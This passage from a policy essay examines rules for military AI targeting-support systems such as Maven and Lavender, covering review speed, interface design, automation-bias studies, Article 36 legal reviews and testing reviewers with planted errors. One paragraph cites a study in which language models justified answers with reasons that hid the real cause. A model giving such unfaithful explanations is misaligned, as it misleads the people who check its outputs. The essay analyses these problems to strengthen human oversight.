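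Limiting speed would also do little to prevent errors that commanders have decided to tolerate. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds in Gaza were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, a stricter threshold for putting names on the list would have helped more than extra time to review each name.

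Existing law gives reasonable support to the idea of a speed limit, but leaves it too vague for an inspector to apply. States that want a limit would have to write it down as minimum review times or maximum caseloads.

### Whether faster analysis leaves more time to judge

Supporters of decision-support systems reply that speed and care need not conflict. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said that AI could speed up commanders' decisions and "improve the quality and accuracy of those decisions" (quoted in Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). Supporters also expect AI to reduce the mental load on staff.

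Arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose an analyst spends an hour on each target, 50 minutes gathering information and ten minutes judging it, and software cuts the gathering to five minutes. The analyst can now spend 55 minutes on judgement, or handle four targets an hour and still judge each one for ten minutes. A fourfold increase in pace does not necessarily mean that anyone thinks less about each target.

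But analysts also get to know a case by gathering information about it. An analyst who spends 50 minutes looking through images of a military base may notice a new fence and a sports field, which a five-minute summary could leave out. And an analyst who handles four times as many targets at the same error rate will make four times as many mistakes.

Armed forces also have strong reasons to use the time saved to carry out more attacks or cut staff. Drinkall describes an influential American theory in which success depends on observing, deciding and acting faster than the enemy. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This suggests that the saving went largely into reducing staff, though the comparison covers output and does not show how carefully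 anyone checked.

Researchers could find out which effect dominates by comparing similar units that receive the same software at different times. They would need to know how long people spend examining each target, how many targets each person handles, and how often later investigation shows that a target was wrong. The supporters' case would be strong if examination time rose and wrong targets became rarer while the number of attacks stayed about the same. If each person handled more targets in less time and the share of wrong ones did not fall, the critics would be right.

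Reviewers may reject fewer recommendations because the software has improved or because they have stopped checking them, and only tests with known errors can distinguish the two. Researchers would have to count total harm as well as harm per strike. If the share of strikes that hit the wrong target fell from 4 to 2 per cent while the number of strikes rose from 100 to 400, the number of wrong targets hit would double from four to eight.

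## Turning interface design into written requirements

The interface, meaning a system's screens, warnings and controls, partly determines how many wrong targets reviewers catch. The officer reviewing the brigade's warehouse might see a red marker and the figure 87 per cent, or three dated photographs, two intercepts and a note that nobody has looked inside the building since March. A rule could require the second display, but its drafters would need wording that inspectors can apply and that is not easy for an unwilling army to evade.

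### What the experts recommended

Woodcock records that at the 2023 REAIM session, Jurriaan van Diggelen suggested that systems should present the advantages and drawbacks of several courses of action. Van Diggelen also wanted explanations short enough to read, and thought systems could calculate things such as safety but should leave value judgements to people. Gregor Pavlin described mechanisms that warn users when a system may have become unreliable. Neil Davison wanted users to cross-check outputs against other information.

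The University of Southern Denmark report focuses more on the organisation in which the interface is used. Nadibaidze and colleagues call for protocols that let operators assess outputs critically and consider the legal, strategic and humanitarian effects of a decision. They doubt that a general limit on the pace of targeting is feasible, but want limits in populated areas. They also want guidelines for cases where a correct output could still lead someone to act unlawfully.

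The ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a centre for research in humanitarian law, consulted legal, military and technical experts over two years. In April 2025, the ICRC sent the UN Secretary-General 16 preliminary recommendations that built on the report of that consultation and on Holland Michel's study, according to the ICRC's *AI in Military Decision Making*. In that submission, the ICRC repeated its view that decision-support systems must support human decisions and never replace them. In its observations on Holland Michel's study, the ICRC proposes more practical measures, including technical standards, that would let users understand and challenge outputs, check them against another source and have time to deliberate.

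| Recommendation | Source | Concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show several options with their advantages and drawbacks | Woodcock | Design |
| Keep explanations brief | Woodcock | Design |
| Warn users when the system may be unreliable | Woodcock | Design |
| Leave value judgements to people | Woodcock | Design, command practice |
| Let users check outputs against other information | Woodcock; Nadibaidze and colleagues; ICRC | Design, command practice |
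| Enable users to understand and challenge outputs | ICRC | Design, training |
| Preserve time for deliberation | ICRC | Design, command practice |
| Teach staff the typical limits of people and machines | Nadibaidze and colleagues | Training |
| Issue practical guidelines for using outputs | Nadibaidze and colleagues | Training, command practice |
| Limit the pace of decisions in populated areas | Nadibaidze and colleagues | Command practice |
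| Monitor how people use the system in service | Woodcock; Nadibaidze and colleagues | Command practice |

Only three of the eleven concern design alone. A supplier can build a button that opens a second source, but the officer also needs time to use it, which only a commander can provide.

The experts argued for these measures without citing much experimental evidence. Most of the relevant experiments come from medicine and other civilian fields. They can show how a display helps or misleads people, but not how much it would change a targeting staff's error rate.

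### Several options instead of one recommendation

When a system gives a single recommendation, the officer can only accept or reject it. The ICRC warns that a complex system can merge several analyses that each used to involve a person, leaving the user to decide only whether to rely on the result. Showing several options undoes some of this merging. For the warehouse, the screen might offer a guided bomb at three in the morning, artillery fire on the convoy when it reaches open road, or another drone flight before anyone decides. It would show, for each option, how many days of shelling the brigade might avoid, the expected harm to civilians and the facts that nobody has confirmed.

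Van Diggelen expected such a display to make users more critical and help them overcome the system's mistakes. The civilian study in which people saw an AI model's top two answers only partly supports this, because the display helped them much less when the model was wrong.

If an officer needs three minutes to read one option, reading four options for each target takes 12 minutes, so a list of 20 targets takes four hours instead of one.

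A list of options can also give a false impression of choice. If every plan for attacking the warehouse assumes that it holds shells, comparing the plans will not reveal that it actually holds flour. A designer could also place the favoured plan beside two that no sensible officer would choose. A rule could reduce both problems by requiring the system to include an option to wait or gather more information, and to show what new fact would change the recommendation.

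### Showing uncertainty and the age of data

Many systems can attach a probability to an output. The number is useful if it is calibrated, which means that about 80 of every 100 sites scored at 80 per cent are what the system labelled them. Staff can check this only against cases where they know the true answer. They may find a count easier to use than a percentage, for example "in tests, 20 of 100 sites with this score were not depots".

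In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Showing the model's confidence led people to follow its predictions more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall. One reason is that a low confidence score helps only people who have information the model lacks.

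A system's wording also affects how well people judge its accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect each model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The task was civilian question answering, but the finding bears directly on planning assistants that write in fluent, confident prose.

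A confidence score does not show whether the data are out of date. A system could report near-certainty that a database lists a building as part of a naval base when the entry is ten years old. The screen therefore needs to show the data's age separately, and the rule has to specify that age is counted from when a person or sensor last observed the fact that makes the target lawful. The file's editing date is unsuitable because it changes when someone corrects a spelling mistake without looking at the building.

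Supplying the date of each observation may take months of work, because old databases often do not record it. A rule could deal with this by treating undated facts as old.

A single age limit for all information can trigger so many warnings that staff learn to ignore them. If everything older than 30 days appears in red, for example, bridges and runways will fill the screen with red. Armed forces could instead set the limit by how fast each fact can change, such as hours for a parked lorry, weeks for the use of a building and years for a bridge.

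### Warnings about untested conditions

Maven's reported accuracy fell by half or more in bad weather, so users need to know when it is snowing at the target, as well as the system's average accuracy. The simplest warning system compares the present case with a list of tested conditions. If the tests covered only clear daylight images from one type of satellite, then cloud, darkness or a different sensor triggers the warning. Software can also measure how much an image differs statistically from its training images, which may catch conditions nobody thought to list.

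Neither method catches everything. The ICRC points out that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that tests cannot anticipate, and that an enemy may be able to deceive them without operators noticing. Some Maven users reportedly expected the system to warn them about old records. Users who expect a warning may take the lack of one as clearance.

False alarms are the other danger. Suppose a system nominates 500 targets a day, five of them in conditions it cannot handle. A detector that catches four of the five and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest produces about 54 warnings, of which 50 are false. Reviewing each warning for 15 minutes would take staff more than 13 hours a day. People tend to override warnings when there are so many, as doctors do with drug safety alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and colleagues,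 2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. Some of those overrides were correct, which adds to the problem because each justified override makes the next one easier.

A stricter design withholds the recommendation when the system has not been tested in the current conditions. The officer then has no machine advice to defer to and must start from the evidence. But a week of cloud could put a whole region outside the tested conditions, and a commander who needed targets would press for a way to switch the safeguard off. A rule that requires withholding should therefore specify who may override the safeguard.

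### Short explanations

An explanation gives the user a reason for an output. It may list the items that most influenced the output, such as eleven lorries and two intercepts, or highlight the part of an image that led to a label. Van Diggelen thought that users who cannot explain how a system reached its result may follow it blindly, but that explanations must be brief because users may not have time for long ones.

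Experiments support this measure less than its popularity suggests. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

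Biased AI predictions can mislead professionals too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases with AI predictions. The clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent without AI, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw highlights on image features irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have exposed the bias. Accuracy with the highlights still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops may have been due to chance.

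Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes, where checking the AI's path was much less work than finding one. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources.

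For the warehouse, three photographs with their times are therefore more useful than a well-written paragraph on why the site is probably a depot. The paragraph may not describe what produced the output. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, and justified the choice with reasons that did not mention the pattern. Those models are old, but the experiment shows why a rule should require evidence that the user can open and inspect. Requiring only an "explanation" could make matters worse.

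### Judging before seeing the advice

An interface can also hide the system's recommendation until the officer has examined the evidence and recorded a view. The officer can then compare that view with the recommendation, and any difference between them is visible.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants changed ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an armed force that chooses an interface based on user ratings may reject the designs that best prevent it.

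Specialists reacted less selectively in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task, but it seems to have made the radiologists more attached to their own answers, which helps only if those answers are good.

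It does not remove automation bias either. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey also answered first, and they still often changed their answers when the advice differed.

In targeting, unlike in the experiments, the officer knows as soon as a file arrives that the system nominated the site. An armed force could mix in sites that the system examined but did not nominate, so that the officer has to judge each on its merits. At 12 minutes a file, adding four such files to six nominations would increase the work from 72 minutes to two hours. Some officers would still enter "lawful" every time to reach the recommendation faster. The measure suits planned attacks on buildings but makes little sense for a crew with seconds to identify a missile.

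### A required second source

A duty to consult a second source has the firmest legal basis of these measures, because the ICRC doubts that relying on a single output satisfies the obligation to assess the available information. How much this duty protects civilians depends on whether the sources are independent. If a system wrongly labels five of every 100 civilian buildings as military, and a separate check wrongly confirms one in ten of those errors, one civilian building in 200 would still be labelled military after the check. If the second source had copied the system's label, all five in every 100 would still be mislabelled.

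Intelligence work often produces copies of the same information. One intercepted call can appear in an analyst's report, a database and a language model's summary, and look like three confirmations. A rule should therefore count two sources as separate only if neither derives from the other, and should require the interface to show where each came from. It should also require a new observation when the question is whether something has changed, since two independent records from 2012 would both have placed the Minab school inside the base.

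Looking at a commercial map takes a minute or two, while a drone flight to the brigade's warehouse might take half a day and expose the drone to enemy fire. The map might have been enough at Minab, since Albergotti's sources say the school had a listing on Google Maps. The rule could accept the map as a first check and require a drone flight only where the map, the system and the file conflict, or where many civilians are nearby.

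People also tend to look for sources that agree with them, so an analyst who is required to find one confirming source will usually find one. A requirement to search for signs of civilian use, and to record what the search covered, is harder to satisfy by habit. The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives this measure some indirect support, but its participants were checking published facts, and much of the information that matters in targeting has never been published.

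### No single score for proportionality

An interface can undo a legal rule that people must judge proportionality. If the warehouse strike appears as "proportionality: 0.82" or as a green light, somebody has already done the weighing, and the officer cannot see who did it or how. Van Diggelen's distinction between calculations and value judgements suggests that the interface should show the estimated deaths in each scenario separately from the expected days without shelling, and leave the weighing to the commander.

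There is a reasonable case for a score, because a published formula would expose its weights to criticism and make it quicker to compare 50 possible strikes. But as Davison objected at the REAIM session, an algorithm supplies only a technical proxy for a legal judgement. A commander who has a precise-looking number may stop considering what it leaves out.

The prohibition on combined scores is easy to evade with colours or sorting. A list sorted by "priority" combines advantage, risk and certainty just as a single number does. Drafters could allow sorting by any one quantity that the screen names, such as expected civilian deaths or the age of the last observation, and forbid any score, colour or order that combines civilian harm with military advantage. Staff would compare strikes somewhat more slowly. The case for this measure rests more on the legal argument than on experiments.

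### A drafting example

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states "should provide" three things for autonomous weapons to promote human responsibility and reduce the risk of unintended engagements: "understandable human-machine interfaces", guidance and training. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed this paragraph because these measures help users gain a functional understanding of a system.

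The phrase leaves open who must understand the interface, what they must understand about the system, and how anyone would know whether they do. The group debated this issue in its last week. In a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explains that he changed a related paragraph so that states would ensure that a system can be understood, because understanding itself is difficult to ensure. The new wording is easier for states to promise, but an engineer with enough time can understand many displays that a tired officer cannot. In another United Nations transcript, Britain's delegate offered part of an answer by proposing that outputs be explainable to those who make decisions about a system's development and use.

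A first attempt at a duty for decision support might list what the screen must contain:

*The interface shall show users the main reasons for each recommendation, its uncertainty and the age of its data.*

An inspector can check this by looking at the screen, but a ministry could comply on paper within a week. It could put the reasons in an annex behind four menus, label every output "high confidence" and display the date the file was last saved. It could also define the "users" as the supplier's engineers and rename its recommendations "leads", while still giving officers 20 seconds for each name.

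A better version specifies what people must be able to do:

*A State shall not use a decision-support system in attacks until examiners independent of the unit and the supplier have established that the people who will review its outputs, with the display, other sources and time they will have in operations, can:*

*(a) identify the evidence for an output, where it came from and when someone or something last observed the facts;*

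*(b) recognise when conditions differ from those in which the State tested the system;*

*(c) reject at least four in five outputs that the examiners know to be wrong, and no more than one in ten that they know to be right.*

*The examiners shall choose the reviewers and the cases. In operations, no reviewer shall have less time for each output than the reviewers had in the examination. "Output" means any information that singles out a person or object for possible attack.*

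The ministry's workarounds now mostly fail. Reasons hidden behind four menus will not help reviewers who are short of time, and identical confidence labels will not help them find errors. Engineers cannot take the test for the officers, and calling an output a "lead" does not change what it is. Reviewers who reject everything fail the second half of (c). If reviewers passed with ten minutes for each target, a commander who wants 12 targets an hour needs two reviewers.

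The figures are illustrative, and catching 80 per cent of errors is not a demanding standard. In the hypothetical district, reviewers who caught that share still left 98 non-combatants on the list. A state could also choose a friendly examiner or supply unusually easy cases, so the clause needs rules for testing and records of how much time reviewers had.

At the Geneva talks, Türkiye's delegate said that the group's report creates no new obligations and does not require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. There is no reason to think that Türkiye said this in bad faith, but a state that attached the same understandings to the new clause could argue that existing law requires no examination, so the clause requires none either. The only reliable answer is to state in the clause that the duty applies in addition to existing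 obligations, though this will lose some votes. The understanding about source code would weaken the clause less, because examiners need the screen, the reviewers and a set of cases, but not the code.

The change from "should" to "shall" also matters. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers objected to the Geneva text because it presented testing and training as recommendations instead of obligations. No treaty is about to settle the matter, because the CCW's November conference gave no mandate to negotiate one (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The clause could take effect sooner in purchase contracts. A summary of research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, posted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the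 phase at which states specify requirements for human-machine interaction. A ministry that put the clause in its contract could refuse to pay for a system whose reviewers failed.

### Fixed design rules or performance goals

One of the two drafts is a fixed design rule, which prescribes a feature, such as the date of the last observation beside every target. The other is a performance goal. It might require that reviewers catch a set share of errors, but it leaves the design to the supplier.

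Fixed rules are easy to check. An official from a small state can see whether a screen shows the required date, without recruiting reviewers or building test cases. Suppliers know what to build, and if the date is missing, nobody can argue that the rule was met. But a fixed rule can require something that does not work, and changing a treaty takes years. A treaty drafted in 2020 might well have made explanations compulsory, and experiments since then suggest that the wrong kind of explanation would have increased trust in bad advice.

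A performance goal avoids committing everyone to one design. It also suits language models, whose answers and layout may differ with each request. An army could use options, hidden recommendations or a design not yet invented, provided its reviewers catch the errors. But the result holds only for the people and conditions examined, and the examination takes money and staff time. A goal also has little effect without a measure. In its December draft, the GGE told states to mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", which gives an inspector no standard for finding a breach.

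Nadibaidze and colleagues want operational standards developed from the bottom up to accompany international rules. Aviation, which Pavlin held up as a model, uses both specific and broad requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration's standards for airliners reserve red for warnings and amber or yellow for cautions, so that pilots don't have to relearn the colours when they change aircraft. The standards also require manufacturers to design equipment that trained crews can use to perform their tasks safely, which leaves room for new cockpit designs.

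A rule on decision support could divide the work in a similar way. It would prescribe the few things that a reviewer cannot supply through skill or effort: the origin of each item of evidence, the date of the last observation, a warning when listed conditions fall outside the tests, and a ban on scores that combine civilian harm with military advantage. A performance goal would cover the rest, including explanations, the number of options and whether reviewers form their own judgment first, because the evidence on those is mixed and may change. A system would have to meet both parts. If the examiners happened to choose recent cases, reviewers might catch nine in ten errors on a screen without dates, but they would still be unable to tell when a record was ten years old.

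## Testing and legally reviewing the system together with its users

To test whether reviewers catch wrong outputs, examiners must decide which cases to use, how many they need and when to test again. Some armed forces already have lawyers and engineers who could organise these tests, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons. States and scholars have not settled whether this requirement covers software that only advises people.

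### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Hardly any targeting software would be unlawful in every use, so reviewers will rarely reject it outright, but they can approve it on conditions, such as a ban on using it at night. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) stresses that a state buying a system must conduct its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's findings.

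According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, some states drafting the Protocol proposed an international mechanism for assessing new weapons. The proposal lacked wide support, so each state reviews its own weapons.

### Whether advice can be a means or method of warfare

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Buchan takes a weapon to be an instrument that can carry out attacks, which excludes a tool that only produces a list. Such a tool could still be part of a weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a review of a missile system must consider a targeting sensor installed in it. Buchan regards Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. With decision support, a person's approval interrupts the chain.

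"Means of warfare" is a more promising category. One definition Buchan quotes covers equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Buchan concludes that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy are means of warfare because they help people identify targets, even though people make the final decisions. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is not a means of warfare.

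Woodcock records that Klaudia Klonowska called for an "expansive interpretation" of Article 36 at the 2023 REAIM session. She would include decision-support systems that are critical to targeting, because they substantially affect the means and methods of warfare. In her academic work, she proposes reviewing an item only if it makes IHL harder to apply, is integral to military decisions, significantly affects operations and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. Most logistics software would not meet all four conditions and so would not be reviewed.

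The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* treats AI built into a weapon as a means of warfare, and AI that influences how armed forces use a weapon as a method of warfare. The ICRC therefore holds that states "must" conduct a legal review of decision-support systems that form part of the process in which they expect to use a weapon. For other systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it asks states only to consider a review, at least as good practice.

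States that prefer a narrow reading have good arguments too. Lawyers long treated "means" as another word for weapons. An ICRC blog post (2022) accepts that cyber espionage falls outside Article 36 because it only collects information. A state could argue that software for sorting intercepts is closer to espionage than to a missile. Workload is another concern. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews. If their lawyers also had to examine every program that contributes to a target file, they might approve software in bulk and have less time for actual weapons. And because states usually classify their reviews, a wider duty would mostly produce more documents that outsiders cannot read.

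The broad reading would also have little effect on the United States and Israel, whose software features in the most serious reports, because neither is a party to the Protocol. Both review weapons, but the United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel praises legal reviews without calling them a customary obligation.

The textual argument is weak for a target-nomination tool, because the tool turns collected information into proposals for attacks. The workload objection is persuasive against reviewing every database, but much less so against reviewing software that singles out targets. Secrecy is a reason to improve the reviews, since dropping them would leave even less to check. States outside the Protocol are a harder problem. Buchan argues that the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL also requires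 a review before a system enters service. That duty binds the United States and Israel, but governments that describe their reviews as policy rather than a legal duty will probably reject the argument.

A drafter can avoid the dispute by creating a separate duty:

*A State shall review each system covered by this rule before first use, and after any change that could affect its outputs or the way people use them, whether or not the State regards the system as a weapon, means or method of warfare.*

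Any state that accepted this clause would have to review its nomination tools, including a state outside Additional Protocol I.

### Reviewing a target-nomination tool

Suppose the brigade's ministry wants to buy a tool that nominates ammunition depots as targets. The reviewers begin with its intended use. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that regulators should discuss particular systems and their uses instead of AI in general, and this applies to reviewers too. Because "supports targeting" is too vague to test, they test whether the tool finds buildings that hold artillery shells, in the farmland east of the river, for strikes planned at least six hours ahead. The ICRC recommends asking even earlier whether an armed force should use such a tool for the task at all.

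Next, the reviewers examine the training data. If the supplier took its labels from old strike reports, and nobody confirmed that the buildings in those reports held ammunition, the tool may have learned to repeat earlier guesses. The reviewers would also check how many ordinary farm warehouses were among the training images, because a tool trained only on images of depots and empty fields may classify any large shed with lorries outside as a depot.

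They then compare the test conditions with the intended use. The ICRC wants tests to simulate enemy deception and realistic civilian activity. In this case, the tests should include harvest time, when farmers' lorries come and go all night, and an enemy who hides shells in a dairy. Buchan warns that compliance nobody can explain may be "more luck than judgement", so good scores alone are not enough.

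The ministry's review includes the users and the time they have for each file. The ICRC recommends training people on the specific system, including how it produces its outputs, where it fails and how an enemy might deceive it.

When legal reviewers assess an ordinary weapon, they can leave much of the judgment about the rules of distinction and proportionality to the commander, who knows the circumstances of each attack. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, argue that reviews of AI used in targeting have to assess compliance with those rules as well. Reviewers cannot judge strikes that nobody has planned yet, but Buchan proposes that they ask whether a system makes it harder for commanders to comply, and attach conditions if it does.

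The conditions might limit this tool to buildings and to daylight images from the satellites used in the tests, make nominations lapse after 24 hours, and allow each trained reviewer no more than 40 files in an eight-hour shift. The armed force would write these conditions into its operating procedures. They are the most useful product of the review because they show a commander what the tests do not support.

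### Testing people and software as one unit

An audience member at the REAIM session asked whether armed forces should certify operators together with the system, by checking whether the operators understand how it behaves and fails. Jurriaan van Diggelen replied that engineers traditionally test in separate disciplines and that AI requires merging those disciplines.

Testing a tool and its reviewers separately can make the system look safer than it is. Suppose a tool nominates 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers caught 80 per cent of the errors in a general training exercise. Combining the two results predicts that ten wrong targets will remain. But the cases that confuse the software, such as a dairy with military lorries outside, may also confuse people. If the reviewers catch only 40 per cent of the tool's errors, 30 wrong targets will remain. Only a test in which trained reviewers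 work with the tool's own output can show how many of its errors they catch.

The most direct method is to plant errors. Testers take real files, alter some so that the nomination is wrong, and mix them with correct ones. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether screeners notice. For targeting, the planted errors should resemble those that occur in real files. One file might present a single intercept as three separate reports. Another might rest on an outdated record, as at Minab, with a recent photograph available to users who look for it. Such a test before the Iran war could have shown whether Maven's users checked the photograph or waited for the software to warn them.

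Testers have to choose how often to plant an error. If half of the files are wrong, reviewers soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in ordinary work. If only one in 100 is wrong, a test with 50 planted errors needs 5,000 files, which would take 1,000 hours at 12 minutes each. One in ten is a reasonable compromise that needs 500 files and 100 hours, though it probably still overstates how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work.

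The number of planted errors also limits what a test can prove. Suppose a rule requires reviewers to catch at least 80 per cent of errors. A team whose true rate is only 70 per cent would still catch 40 or more of 50 planted errors about one time in 13, so a score of exactly 80 per cent is weak evidence that a team meets the rule. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is above 80 per cent, a team has to catch at least 45 of the 50.

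Armed forces should run these tests on a copy of the system with recorded data. Planting errors in live operations would make the tests more realistic, but an error that everyone missed could lead to a real strike. Reviewers may concentrate harder when they know that nobody will act on their decisions, so the results are best read as an upper limit on how well they would perform in live operations.

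### How many trials show 99.9 per cent correctness

Gregor Pavlin said at the same session that testers would have to try a system in almost all possible situations to show that it is correct in 99.9 per cent of cases.

If a system errs in one case in 1,000, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is 0.999 to the power of *n*. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

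0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 trials without an error. If they plan from the start to tolerate one error, they need about 4,740. When each trial is a file that a person reviews for 12 minutes, 2,995 trials take 599 hours, or 20 ten-hour days for three reviewers. Showing 99 per cent correctness takes 299 trials, which the same reviewers can finish in two days.

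Even a system that errs only once in 10,000 cases has about a one in four chance of failing the longer test by making at least one mistake in 2,995 trials. A supplier might then repeat the test until the system passes, which would make the result meaningless. An independent examiner should therefore set the number of trials in advance and report every attempt.

The result applies only to the kinds of cases in the sample. If 60 of the 2,995 images showed snow and the tool made no errors on them, testers could claim only about 95 per cent correctness in snow. To show 99.9 per cent correctness for each combination of three sensors, four kinds of weather and five kinds of terrain, they would need 60 separate sets, or 179,700 trials. The cases must also differ from one another, because 3,000 photographs of the same warehouse are closer to one trial than to 3,000. To show that the tool wrongly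 nominates fewer than one civilian building in 1,000, all 2,995 cases must be civilian buildings.

No sample size can settle which error rate is acceptable. Israeli officers described a sample check of Lavender's list. If the sample was random and covered 300 names, the margin of error was about three and a half percentage points. That would have been precise enough to show that roughly one name in ten was wrong, and commanders reportedly used the list anyway.

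### When the software or the war changes

A new version of a model is a different system, so trials of the old version do not establish its error rate. If the supplier updates the tool every month and a full test takes 20 days, the reviewers will spend nearly all their time testing. Lawyers and engineers therefore need to decide which checks each type of change requires.

Buchan would require a new legal review only after a material change, such as altering a program that defends a network so that it attacks the enemy's, and not after a change that makes a drone lighter and reduces its fuel use. British policy, as Buchan quotes it, requires further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, look to reviews of cyber weapons for guidance because those weapons also evolve. For machine learning, the size of an update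 is a poor guide, because a small adjustment can change which buildings end up on the list. The ICRC's criterion, whether a change alters the system's function or effects, is better, but applying it requires someone to measure the effects.

One way to test an update is to run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 stored cases. If they disagree on 30, analysts can examine all 30 in six hours. Versions that agree on the stored cases may still differ on others, and developers who know the cases may tune the software to them, so examiners should keep some hidden and replace them regularly.

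Some changes that call for a new test involve no new software:

| Change | What to repeat | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier redesigns the screen | Test with reviewers | People may overlook different things |
| The supplier retrains the model | All tests; legal review if the effects differ | The old results concern another model |
| An administrator lowers the score needed for nomination | All tests and the legal review | More civilian buildings may reach the list |
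| A commander doubles the number of files per shift | Test with reviewers | Each file gets half the time |
| The enemy starts moving shells in bakery vans | Tests on recent cases | The old cases no longer resemble the war |
| The armed force extends the tool from buildings to people | Everything | The data, the likely errors and the legal questions all differ |

The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. A system may be least reliable in the first weeks of a war, when commanders want the most targets from it. If reviews of actual operations show that a system performs worse than expected, the ICRC recommends running new tests and suspending the system until developers have fixed the fault and others have tested and reviewed it again.

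An armed force can discover a serious deterioration in the system within days by checking small random samples. If an independent team re-examines 50 randomly chosen nominations a week and the error rate suddenly jumps to 5 per cent, the team has a 92 per cent chance of drawing at least one wrong nomination that week, though it must still recognise the error. Such samples are too small to prove very high accuracy. A week in which the team finds no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below 6 per cent, and even a year of these checks could not prove 99.9 per cent correctness.

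### Certification on the model of aviation

Pavlin and van Diggelen both recommended learning from aviation. Its licensing system would transfer well. An airline pilot needs a general licence and a qualification for the type of aircraft, and must pass regular simulator checks. A reviewer of targets could likewise hold a qualification for one system, and the qualification would lapse after a long absence or a major update to the system.

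The shared vocabulary that Pavlin admired is worth copying too. If a supplier counts a wrongly labelled building as an error only when the system was more than 90 per cent confident, but the commander thinks the figure includes every wrong label, the commander will misread the test report. Armed forces could also study near misses, as aviation does. A reviewer who finds a clinic on a target list should be able to report it without blame, and other units with the same software should hear about it within hours.

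Aviation also shows how certification can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings triggered an automatic control. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly, but its simulator tests left out the other alarms that such readings would set off. Testing the crew and the aircraft together under realistic conditions might have exposed the mistake.

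Armed forces often do not publish their findings as civil investigators do, which makes the comparison harder, but independent certification is still possible. Britain created a Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after an official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan that killed 14 people. It is part of the defence ministry but regulates the units that fly. A similar body for targeting software could review classified test results without publishing them.

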